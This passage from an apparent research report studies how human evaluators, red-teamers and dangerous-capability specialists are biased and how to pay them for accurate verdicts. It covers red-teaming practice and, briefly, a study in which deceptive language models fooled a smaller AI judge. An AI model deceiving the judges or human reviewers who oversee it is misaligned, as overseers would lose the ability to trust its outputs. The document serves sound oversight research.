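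Senior readers may resist the AI's errors better because they recognise what caused them. The false findings on the brain scans included unusual but harmless blood vessels, which an experienced reader has probably seen many times. Juniors may also be less confident in their own readings. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reported that the inexperienced mammogram readers were less confident in their ratings than the others. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, juniors and non-specialists are generally more likely to agree with an AI when it is wrong.

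The reasons a language model gives for its verdict can also mislead people. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people recruited online checked factual claims using a model's explanations. When an explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than people who had no help.

Doctors trained to use language models are also vulnerable to wrong advice. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors were given six cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. According to the registration on Veeva, the trial enrolled 44 doctors registered in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a course on using such models. One group received correct advice on every case, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three. The newsletter AI-Rx reports average diagnostic accuracy of 84.9% for the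 first group and 73.3% for the second. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those was about 23 points lower. AI-Rx attributes the loss to exposure to AI, but both groups had AI advice, so the trial shows how much worse doctors did when some of the advice was wrong and doesn't show how they would have done without it.

An evaluator can also judge correctly and then not act on that judgement. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainee doctors saw wrong risk estimates from an AI, then categorised breast scans and recommended what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly, they changed their recommendation to match the AI's estimate. Similarly, a rater reviewing an AI's grading might list the right faults in an answer but leave the AI's overall mark unchanged.

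### Radiologists who gave good advice too little weight

In the largest of these medical experiments, the main problem was that experts rejected the AI's estimates when they shouldn't have. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that patients had various chest conditions. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's history or both. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five chest specialists.

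By that measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's but became no more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI rated a condition as very unlikely, and fell when the AI's estimate was uncertain.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined the two sources of evidence. The model uses odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

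log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the AI's output is if the patient has the disease than if the patient does not. Someone who weighed everything correctly would have b = 1 and d = 1. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight.

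Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the two sources are independent, the correct odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. With the estimated weights, her estimate rises to only 32%.

The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. An estimate of 30% may be high for patients in general but still reassuring about a patient whose X-ray has already worried the radiologist. When the AI gave estimates between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own, although correct reasoning would on average have lowered them. This second mistake explains why the AI could make their judgments worse. If they had only given its estimates too little weight, the AI would still have helped a little.

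Neither a radiologist's experience nor her accuracy without AI reliably predicted how much she would gain from using it. About half of the radiologists improved. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Martin, who found larger gains among those who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

These results are compatible with the mammogram study. A radiologist who gives the AI a quarter of its proper weight can still adopt its wrong answer if the AI's confidence is high and she was unsure to begin with. The two studies also presented the AI's output differently. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists a single category from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, while Agarwal and colleagues showed them probabilities, after they had studied 50 examples of the AI's output.

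Fact-checkers can undervalue AI in the same way. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, a researcher described giving fact-checkers an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than if they had simply accepted its verdict.

### What pay changes

Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether paying for accuracy helps, by randomly offering some of the radiologists a chance to win $120. The closer their estimates were to the panel's verdicts, the better their odds. The bonus had no detectable effect on accuracy, with or without AI. On X-rays alone, the average error was 0.22 in both groups, and the confidence interval rules out an improvement of more than about a tenth. Radiologists offered the bonus seemed to move closer to the AI's estimates, but the incentive effects taken together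 were not statistically significant.

Experiments on non-specialists have had mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged answers with different kinds of AI assistance or none, and some could earn a bonus for accuracy. The bonus seemed to help unassisted raters on the harder items, which the AI got wrong, though the effect was barely significant (p = 0.049). It did not reduce over-reliance on the AI. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgements still did much worse on those items than unassisted raters. With the bonus in place, assistance that supplied search results and evidence caused no detectable over-reliance.

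A bonus also made no meaningful difference in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where annotators corrected labels suggested by an AI. Only the top performers received it, so annotators who doubted they would win it had little reason to try harder. Attitudes toward AI mattered more than the bonus. Annotators who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they corrected more of its mistakes. This conflicts with the Greek result, where general distrust gave no protection, but attitudes were not randomly assigned, so other differences between annotators may explain the link.

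In one experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), 114 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. A larger bonus made them less likely to follow its mistakes. Highlighting the AI's suggested route reduced this over-reliance more than two and a half times as much, presumably because it made wrong turns easier to see.

Pay also helped in the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, recovering about a third of the accuracy that people had lost to wrong AI advice. In both cases people had an easy way to avoid the AI's mistake. Anyone can trace a route through a maze, and a person who can't remember a film can ignore the advice or decline the question. A radiologist has no comparable check for a faint shadow, and is probably already reading it as carefully as she can. This fits Camerer and Hogarth's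 account that extra effort helps only people who already have a suitable method. By the same reasoning, a bonus should have helped the Greek teachers more than it helped the radiologists, but nobody has compared the two directly.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites an experiment by Stone and Ziebart in which people whose pay depended on their performance looked at more of the available information, took longer and chose more accurately than people whose rewards were random. Performance pay could have a similar effect on evaluators who can open the sources behind an AI's verdict, as long as the bonus is worth the time.

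Even with a bonus for correct verdicts, checking an AI's verdict often won't be worth an evaluator's time if the AI is usually right. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and a two-minute check would catch 60% of its mistakes without introducing new ones. Checking raises the chance of a correct final verdict by only 0.05 × 0.6, or 3 percentage points, so a $1 bonus for a correct verdict makes the check worth an average of 3 cents. An evaluator who is paid by the item and normally earns $60 an hour gives up $2 to make that check. The bonus would have to be about $67 for the evaluator to break even, or about $333 if the AI were right 99% of the time.

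A developer could instead offer evaluators a large reward for each AI mistake they catch. It would then also need to penalize them for overturning correct verdicts, so that they can't earn more just by rejecting more verdicts.

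## What biases affect red-teamers and specialists who test for dangerous abilities?

Unlike an evaluator who corrects an AI's verdict on a given case, a red-teamer has to search for cases, so bias can affect where she looks, when she gives up and how seriously she rates what she finds. The same is true of the biologists, chemists and other specialists whom developers hire to find out whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

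### What red-teamers are paid to find

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) documents an early red team in unusual detail. Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States to talk to its chatbots and try to get harmful replies. Most came from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Another 17 came from the freelancing site Upwork and earned $20 an hour.

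Paying workers by the set rewards volume. Some sent the same request again and again with a word or two changed, so they could finish more sets without thinking about whether the attempts were useful. About 50 people produced 80% of the 38,961 attempts. When Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for this, their comparisons between models hardly changed.

The workers chose their own topics, and the instructions encouraged them to stay within their tolerance for upsetting material. This protected them but also affected which harms they looked for. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were the most common themes. Nobody tried anything involving computer code, although some of the models' training data was code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the collection. A short list of failures in some area may therefore mean either that the model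 is safe there or that few people tested it.

Red-teamers paid by the hour have no financial reason to pad their findings, but they earn the same for repeating a familiar search as for attempting a hard one. Paying per finding gives them a reason to keep searching. Companies do this through bug bounties, which reward outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report. Anthropic lists a bug bounty among its protections against misuse of Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it released in 2026.

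Bounties encourage red-teamers to look for faults that are quick to find and easy to count. Suppose a company pays $500 for any harmful output. A red-teamer who finds a trivial one in two hours earns $250 an hour. If a 40-hour search for a serious one succeeds only one time in five, it earns $2.50 an hour on average. The company would have to pay $50,000 for the serious fault to make the two searches equally profitable. Most bounty schemes could narrow this gap by paying more for worse faults, but that would give red-teamers a reason to exaggerate the severity of what they find.

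Competitions have a similar weakness. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, more than 2,000 people took 50-minute turns trying to score points against chatbots from several companies, which left little time for slower methods. Prizes also give contestants a reason not to share promising leads.

The padding by Anthropic's crowd workers is direct evidence of piecework's effects. The rest is inferred from the incentives, since nobody seems to have randomly assigned red-teamers to different pay schemes.

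### Agreement about what is harmful

Anthropic didn't define "harmful" for its red team. After each conversation, the worker rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4. Three other people then rated 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which handles more than two raters. It was 0.32 across all four raters, and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Leaving out the original worker raised it to 0.55.

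That last rise is small, but it suggests that people judge their own attempts by a slightly different standard than others do. The kappas don't show whether that standard is more generous. These workers also earned nothing extra for a successful attempt, so the figures can't show how much a bounty would inflate the ratings.

Some red-teaming attempts asked for dangerous technical information, and Anthropic didn't know whether the workers had the expertise to judge the replies. A layperson can tell that a chatbot has agreed to help, but not whether its help would work.

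Later researchers have often not settled what counts as harm either. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Many researchers use software to judge whether an output is harmful, so the team ran eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 outputs. One team member also labelled the outputs by hand.

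All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the outputs, or 89%. They agreed so often because most of the outputs were plainly harmless. The 112 outputs on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 that the human had labelled harmful. One evaluator found the first of two models significantly safer and another leaned towards the second, although the human labels showed little difference between them.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether the model did what it was asked with whether the result could hurt anyone. A chatbot that answers a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates has complied, but nobody would be fooled. Wan and colleagues also noticed that annotators could apply a written definition only as well as their own knowledge allowed. Someone with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar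 country because it sounds plausible. The human labels came from a single person, so they are a point of comparison rather than ground truth.

### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested volunteers on an artificial version of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* calls the effect very robust and notes that airport security officers and trained radiologists show it too.

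The best evidence on professionals comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013). *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* tested radiologists who read mammograms at a Boston hospital. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the researchers slipped 100 cases, half of them with cancer, into the department's normal work at a rate of one or two a week, so cancer stayed rare. A group of radiologists also read all 100 cases in a single session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session.

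Wolfe told WBUR (2011) that the 30% figure did not reflect how the radiologists ordinarily perform, because the set included many difficult cases. The two figures can still be soundly compared, since both are based on the same cancers.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* shows that when targets become rare, both radiologists and novices miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms. In signal detection theory, much of this effect is therefore a higher threshold for reporting a target. People may also stop looking sooner, and their minds may wander. In an experiment with 60 members of the public, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) trace most of the misses to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

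Making people search more carefully has mostly failed to reduce the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists failed attempts, including showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at and making them wait before answering. Filming people made them better at finding targets in general, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. Having two people search has had mixed results.

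Rewards look more promising. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people searching for several kinds of target at once did worse on the rarer ones, but reward reduced this effect. This is a laboratory result, though, and some rewards, such as paying for correct verdicts, can make the problem worse.

Suppose that one transcript in 100 is harmful and a reviewer earns the same amount for every correct verdict. If she approves everything, she is right 99% of the time. To earn more than that, she should flag a transcript only when its warning signs are at least 99 times as likely in a harmful transcript as in a harmless one. For an evaluator with a d′ of 1.68, who would catch 80% of harmful transcripts at a neutral threshold, the most profitable threshold is:

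c = ln(99) / 1.68 ≈ 2.7

At that threshold she catches about 3% of the harmful transcripts. For the neutral threshold to earn her the most, the developer would have to reward a correct flag 99 times as much as a correct approval. She would then catch eight of the ten harmful transcripts in a batch of 1,000, but also flag about 200 harmless ones that somebody else would have to read.

Like the radiologists, reviewers who read chatbot transcripts for signs of misuse or misbehaviour see mostly harmless cases. The size of the effect may differ, since reading isn't the same as scanning an image. But a developer that tests its reviewers on a batch in which half the transcripts are harmful should expect them to do worse at their real work. In the Boston study, that kind of test would have underestimated the miss rate by more than half.

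Mixing known targets into the work can help people find rare ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added displays with a known T and showed them afterwards where it was, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. An earlier version of this method raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Airports already do something similar by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

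But the added targets have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people look for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the known targets. Eye tracking showed that people looked more readily at shapes resembling the letter they had been shown most. Adding crude abuse to the queue might therefore make reviewers better at spotting crude abuse but no better at spotting subtle deception, which is probably what the developer most wants to find.

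### Working for one side

A specialist who tests a model usually works for the company that built it, or for an organisation that the company pays. Research on expert witnesses gives some idea of how this affects judgement. In an experiment published in 2013, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous offenders were, using the same case files. The researchers led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had.

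Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference (d = 0.85) would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. The gap was wider on the scale that left more to the expert's judgement than on the one based mostly on facts such as age and criminal record.

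*Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* calls this tendency "adversarial allegiance". Studies of real court cases had already found that experts' opinions leaned towards the side that hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that such studies can't explain why, since lawyers may choose experts who already agree with them. Murrie's experiment ruled out that explanation by assigning experts to sides. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that the causes include feeling part of a team and giving more weight to evidence that suits the team's case.

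The experts in Murrie's study were outsiders who had never worked for their supposed employer, so hiring external specialists doesn't by itself protect a developer from this bias. Asking them to be careful isn't enough either. Forensic evaluators recommend willpower and introspection as remedies, but they see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves.

The direction of the bias is much less obvious in AI testing. A company that wants to release its model would benefit from low danger ratings, and a specialist who hopes for more work may sense that. But the company has also told her to find problems, and a specialist in biological weapons may have spent her career arguing that people take the threat too lightly. A trial has experts on both sides, so a judge can see how much they disagree. When one developer hires the whole panel, a bias shared by its members, in either direction, would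 look like agreement.

Developers say they use outsiders. Anthropic describes panels of internal and external experts, and lists third-party red-teaming and assessments among the evidence it considers. However, the company makes the final decision about risk itself. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues suggested asking specialist organisations to do some of the testing. They acknowledged that most organisations that red-team their systems have "strong counter-incentives to share their findings".

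### What the specialists expected

Specialists' opinions about dangerous abilities are hard to check, because everyone tries to prevent the outcome they worry about. A laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 allowed one such check. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble part of the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

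For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before the results came out, they asked each group to predict how many novices would complete the three most important tasks. The table shows the median forecasts.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
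|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the least accurate, and the biosecurity experts' medians fell between theirs and the superforecasters'. Each group was small, so the differences between them are uncertain, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result.

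Most of the virologists' error came from misjudging the novices rather than the AI. Their median forecasts imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The virologists seem to have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, as people who have done it for years easily can. In safety testing, a specialist who underestimates how hard a set of instructions is for a beginner to follow will rate a model that supplies them as more dangerous than it is.

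The trial was too small to rule out that AI helped. Only nine people finished all three tasks, four with AI and five without, so the data are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times as likely. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of plausible values still included no effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than current ones.

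Over several weeks in the laboratory, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Specialists don't always overestimate AI. Parry and colleagues note that models' scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected. But it is hard to know what such scores mean. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Hong's novices had help from models that beat experts on tests of biological knowledge, but this help didn't significantly increase the number who completed the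 work.

### Where expert judgement decides

Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and why they considered it safe enough to release. The 2026 cards show that much still depends on a few people's opinions. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns giving people with basic technical training help with known weapons. A model crosses the higher one if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

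Automated tests no longer help much in deciding whether a model crosses the lower threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions where experts had averaged 0.22, and it also passed the mark Anthropic had set on two longer tasks. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether the model crosses this threshold, so the company assumes the model does and applies the matching safeguards.

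For the higher threshold, Anthropic also ran automated tests of biological design, but people have to judge the weaknesses it cites, such as poor strategic judgement, few original ideas and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Experts in chemistry and biology worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a 3 on this scale, and a third gave it 0. The median of those three scores is 3 and the average is 2, so the result depends on which summary is used. The biology experts' median was 2. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4.

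A score on this scale depends partly on who gives it. A leading specialist may learn nothing from advice that would save a competent colleague weeks. The results also depended on how people questioned the model, since users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors. Unlike weather forecasters, these experts will probably never find out whether their scores were right.

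In another exercise, five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. Independent graders scored those teams slightly higher overall, but couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that generalists with AI largely overcame the gap in expertise, which may be right, but nobody carried out the plans. Researchers who rated AI-generated research ideas had found them more impressive as proposals than as finished projects, so the graders here may also have missed an important difference.

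The decisions have also become less clear-cut. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". By August it had changed the threshold, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 was also below the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

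## How can evaluators be paid for accuracy when the right answer is unknown?

Specialists who rate a model's dangers will probably never find out whether they were right, and neither will most people who grade legal memos or research reports, so a developer can't simply pay them for correct ratings. To pay for accuracy, the developer has to compare each verdict with something, such as a later result, an answer it already knows, other people's verdicts, or a second review by someone it trusts. It also needs a payment formula, and a badly chosen one can reward people for misstating their beliefs even when the right answer is available.

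### Paying for honest confidence

Wen and colleagues knew the right answer for every program their student evaluators judged. They asked the students for a verdict and their confidence in it, and based the bonus on both. In the table, p is the evaluator's real chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Expected pay | Expected pay if p is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
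| Certain | $9 | $1 | 1 + 8p | $5.80 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | 2 + 2p | $3.20 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | 2 | $2.00 |

Claiming certainty pays more than claiming 75% when 1 + 8p is greater than 2 + 2p, that is, when p exceeds 1/6. Anyone who picks the likelier verdict has a p of at least 1/2, so claiming certainty always pays best. Even an evaluator who tossed a coin would expect $5 for claiming to be certain and $2 for admitting to being unsure.

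Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability. The bonus still gave the students a reason to check the code, since raising p from 60% to 80% was worth $1.60. But when a student approved a wrong program with complete confidence, that confidence may have been due to the bonus as much as to the program.

A proper scoring rule removes the reward for exaggerating. The best-known one is quadratic. If q is the stated probability that the verdict is right, a version with a top prize of $9 pays:

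if right: $9 × [1 − (1 − q)²]

if wrong: $9 × (1 − q²)

Weighting the two payments by p and 1 − p gives the expected pay:

$9 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²]

The evaluator's statement affects only the last term, which is a penalty for any gap between q and p. The penalty is zero when q equals p, so evaluators maximize their expected pay by reporting honestly. Someone who is 60% sure can expect to earn $6.84 by saying so and $5.40 by claiming certainty.

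Under the quadratic rule, raising p from 60% to 80% adds only 72 cents to an honest evaluator's expected pay, less than half of what it added under the students' bonus. A developer who used this rule with the same top prize would therefore get more truthful confidence ratings but give evaluators less reason to work for a correct verdict.

People may also misread the rule. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a version in which the formula sets the chance of winning $8 instead of the amount paid. Economists prefer this version because people who dislike risk might otherwise move their answers towards 50% to make their pay more predictable. The researchers asked undergraduates to state the probability that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, with the right answer shown on the screen.

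Suppose there is an 80% chance that the urn is red. A participant who reports 80% has a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. The lower report therefore loses 5 percentage points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue, but red is four times as likely, so the overall chance of the prize falls from 84% to 83%.

When participants saw these numbers, 41.5% of their reports were false, and the false reports tended towards 50%. In another group, the researchers said only that honest reports gave the best chance of winning. That group made false reports 21.7% of the time, and these did not tend towards 50%. A third group started without the numbers but saw their chances of winning after each round, and their false reports rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Evaluators who receive regular bonuses could also learn from their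 payments to report falsely.

The participants were students, and the penalty for a small misstatement was tiny, so professionals with more at stake might do better. But the problem isn't limited to one formula. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concluded that the most popular incentives for reporting beliefs discourage truthful answers. A developer that mainly needs verdicts might be better off paying a simple bonus for correct ones and asking about confidence without paying for it.

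### Gold questions

A scoring rule can set the payment only once the right answer is known, and for most AI outputs it never is. A developer can instead mix gold questions, whose answers are already known, into ordinary work and base the bonus on those alone. Evaluators who can't tell which questions are gold have a reason to take care over all of them.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, modelled this arrangement as a game. The company announces a bonus and a pass mark, and the annotator then decides how much effort to put in. The company can't observe that effort, so it estimates it from the answers to n gold questions and pays the bonus if the estimate reaches the pass mark.

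Adding gold questions makes the estimate more precise, but it helps less than statisticians would normally expect. If annotators kept their effort fixed at a safe distance above the pass mark, their chance of failing through bad luck would shrink exponentially with the number of gold questions, n. But annotators who know the test is reliable can relax until they are only just above the mark, where they can still fail through bad luck. If the company sets the pass mark to produce the effort it wants, the chance of failing shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). If an annotator had a 10% chance of failing unfairly with 25 gold questions and these rates held exactly, 100 questions would reduce the chance to about 4% at the slower rate and to 0.01% at the exponential one.

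The company could drop the pass mark and pay in proportion to measured quality. In related work on preference annotators, Liu and colleagues show that the company's loss from not seeing effort then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that no other kind of contract can make it shrink faster.

In practice, the golden-question model requires questions whose answers are almost certain. If careful people split evenly on a question, the company can't use it to distinguish a thoughtful annotator from one who is guessing. Golden questions must also look like the rest of the work, or annotators will save their effort for the ones they recognise. Annotators can also defeat the system by telling each other which questions to watch for.

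Liu and colleagues chose questions by using a reward model to pick the pairs of answers where it was most confident which one people would prefer. They suggest that experts then filter the selection. This method is cheap, but it can reproduce the biases of the earlier raters whose judgments trained the reward model. If those raters favoured long answers, the model may be most confident about pairs in which the better-liked answer is also much longer. Raters with the same bias would then pass the test and collect the bonus.

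The researchers tried the method on 90 annotators from Prolific, a data-work platform. Each annotator picked the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions, and could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by getting both gold questions right. Half had ordinary-looking gold questions. The others had the same questions with an added line telling them which response to choose, a common attention check in surveys. The table shows how accurate the annotators were on the other seven pairs.

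| | Passed both gold questions | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Questions with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good annotators from poor ones slightly better, but with so few people and items, that difference could easily be chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so a rater could do well on all nine without being able to find a subtle legal error.

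Developers can make harder gold questions by planting errors in sound work. A specialist could take a memo, change one citation and record the change. This works for checking facts, reviewing code and screening transcripts for misbehaviour. But the bonus then encourages evaluators to look for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

When evaluators compare answers by taste, there is no answer key. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether annotators make the same choice when they see the same comparison twice, as a careful person usually should, even though two careful people may disagree. This is a reasonable test for carelessness, but it doesn't protect against bias, since someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

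### Paying people to agree

A developer who doesn't know the right answers can still compare evaluators with each other. The simplest scheme pays a bonus when two evaluators give the same verdict. Suppose each evaluator finds a fault in 20% of the answers in a batch, but the faults are subtle, so when one evaluator finds a fault, a colleague also rejects that answer only 40% of the time. With a $1 bonus for matching, the evaluator who found the fault earns an average of 40 cents by rejecting the answer and 60 cents by approving it. Evaluators would all collect the full bonus if they approved every answer.

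Paying evaluators to agree with each other therefore reinforces any bias that most of them share. This is also true of experts, who may be better than others at predicting what the majority will say.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better method, called peer prediction, in 2005. It rewards an evaluator for a verdict that helps to predict a colleague's verdict. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use this version of the score:

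score = ln P(colleague's verdict, given yours) − ln P(colleague's verdict)

The second term is what anyone would have predicted without seeing your verdict, so agreeing on something common earns little. In the example, a colleague rejects 20% of answers overall, 40% of those you reject and 15% of those you approve. The scores are:

| | Colleague rejects | Colleague approves |
|---|---|---|
| You reject | +0.69 | −0.29 |
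| You approve | −0.29 | +0.06 |

If you have found a fault, rejecting the answer earns an average of 0.4 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 0.29, or about 0.10, while approving it loses about 0.08. If you have found no fault, approving earns 0.01 and rejecting loses 0.14. In both cases you earn more on average by reporting honestly, provided your colleagues do too, and nobody needs to know which answers were faulty.

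The basic proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the verdicts are related, which is unrealistic for people with different training. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately the best strategy without this assumption if the group is large and varied enough. They tested the method on language models instead of people, with a separate model making the predictions. When the models giving answers were deceptive and 5 to 20 times the size of the model assessing them, an AI judge did worse than guessing, while peer prediction worked well across large gaps in size. Unlike models, human raters get tired and can discuss how to earn a bonus, so these results are only indirect evidence about them.

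Peer prediction also fails if evaluators have something easier to agree on than the truth. Suppose 20% of the answers are clumsily written and every evaluator rejects only those, so their verdicts always match. Once the probabilities in the formula reflect this behaviour, each evaluator earns an average of 0.50 per answer, compared with 0.03 for looking for real faults.

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that this problem is general. Their example is students grading each other's essays, where anyone can see length, formatting and grammar at a glance. If people can agree on such cues, no payment formula based only on their reports can guarantee that careful, honest grading pays everyone best. The proof covers formulas that don't need advance knowledge of how people's judgements are related, which includes nearly all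 the practical ones. In some laboratory studies people reported honestly, but in another they settled on matching but uninformative answers.

Raters who paste their questions into the same chatbot will agree with each other without having read anything. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, correct for this by having the developer label the items with a language model as well. Within a group of items that the model gave the same label, two raters gain a point for agreeing about the same item and lose one if their answers to two different items match. Raters who copy the model will match in both cases, so they score about zero. Raters who notice differences that the model missed will agree more often about the same item than about different ones, so they score above zero on average.

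Zhang and colleagues tested this correction on two sets of subjective labels, with simulated cheats. It worked well against raters who sometimes copied and sometimes worked honestly. Raters who study an item and then blend their own view with the chatbot's are harder to catch, and the researchers think that detecting them may require many known answers. A developer could try the same correction for length or formatting by comparing only items that are similar in that respect, but would have to know which cue the raters were using.

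The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and it also rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

answer score = ln(actual share giving that answer) − average of ln(predicted share)

Suppose 40% of evaluators reject a memo because they noticed an invented case. They expect others to have noticed it too, so they predict that 50% will reject. The 60% who missed it predict that only 20% will reject. Rejecting then scores +0.33 and approving scores −0.10, so the evaluators who noticed the invented case earn more despite being in the minority.

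This is an advantage over paying for agreement, but it depends on some people noticing the fault. If nobody does, everyone approves the memo and predicts that others will too, so the scores don't reveal the fault. Prelec's original version also needs a very large group to guarantee that honesty is rewarded. Later versions work with as few as three people, but Gao and colleagues' proof also applies to those versions.

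### Random re-checks

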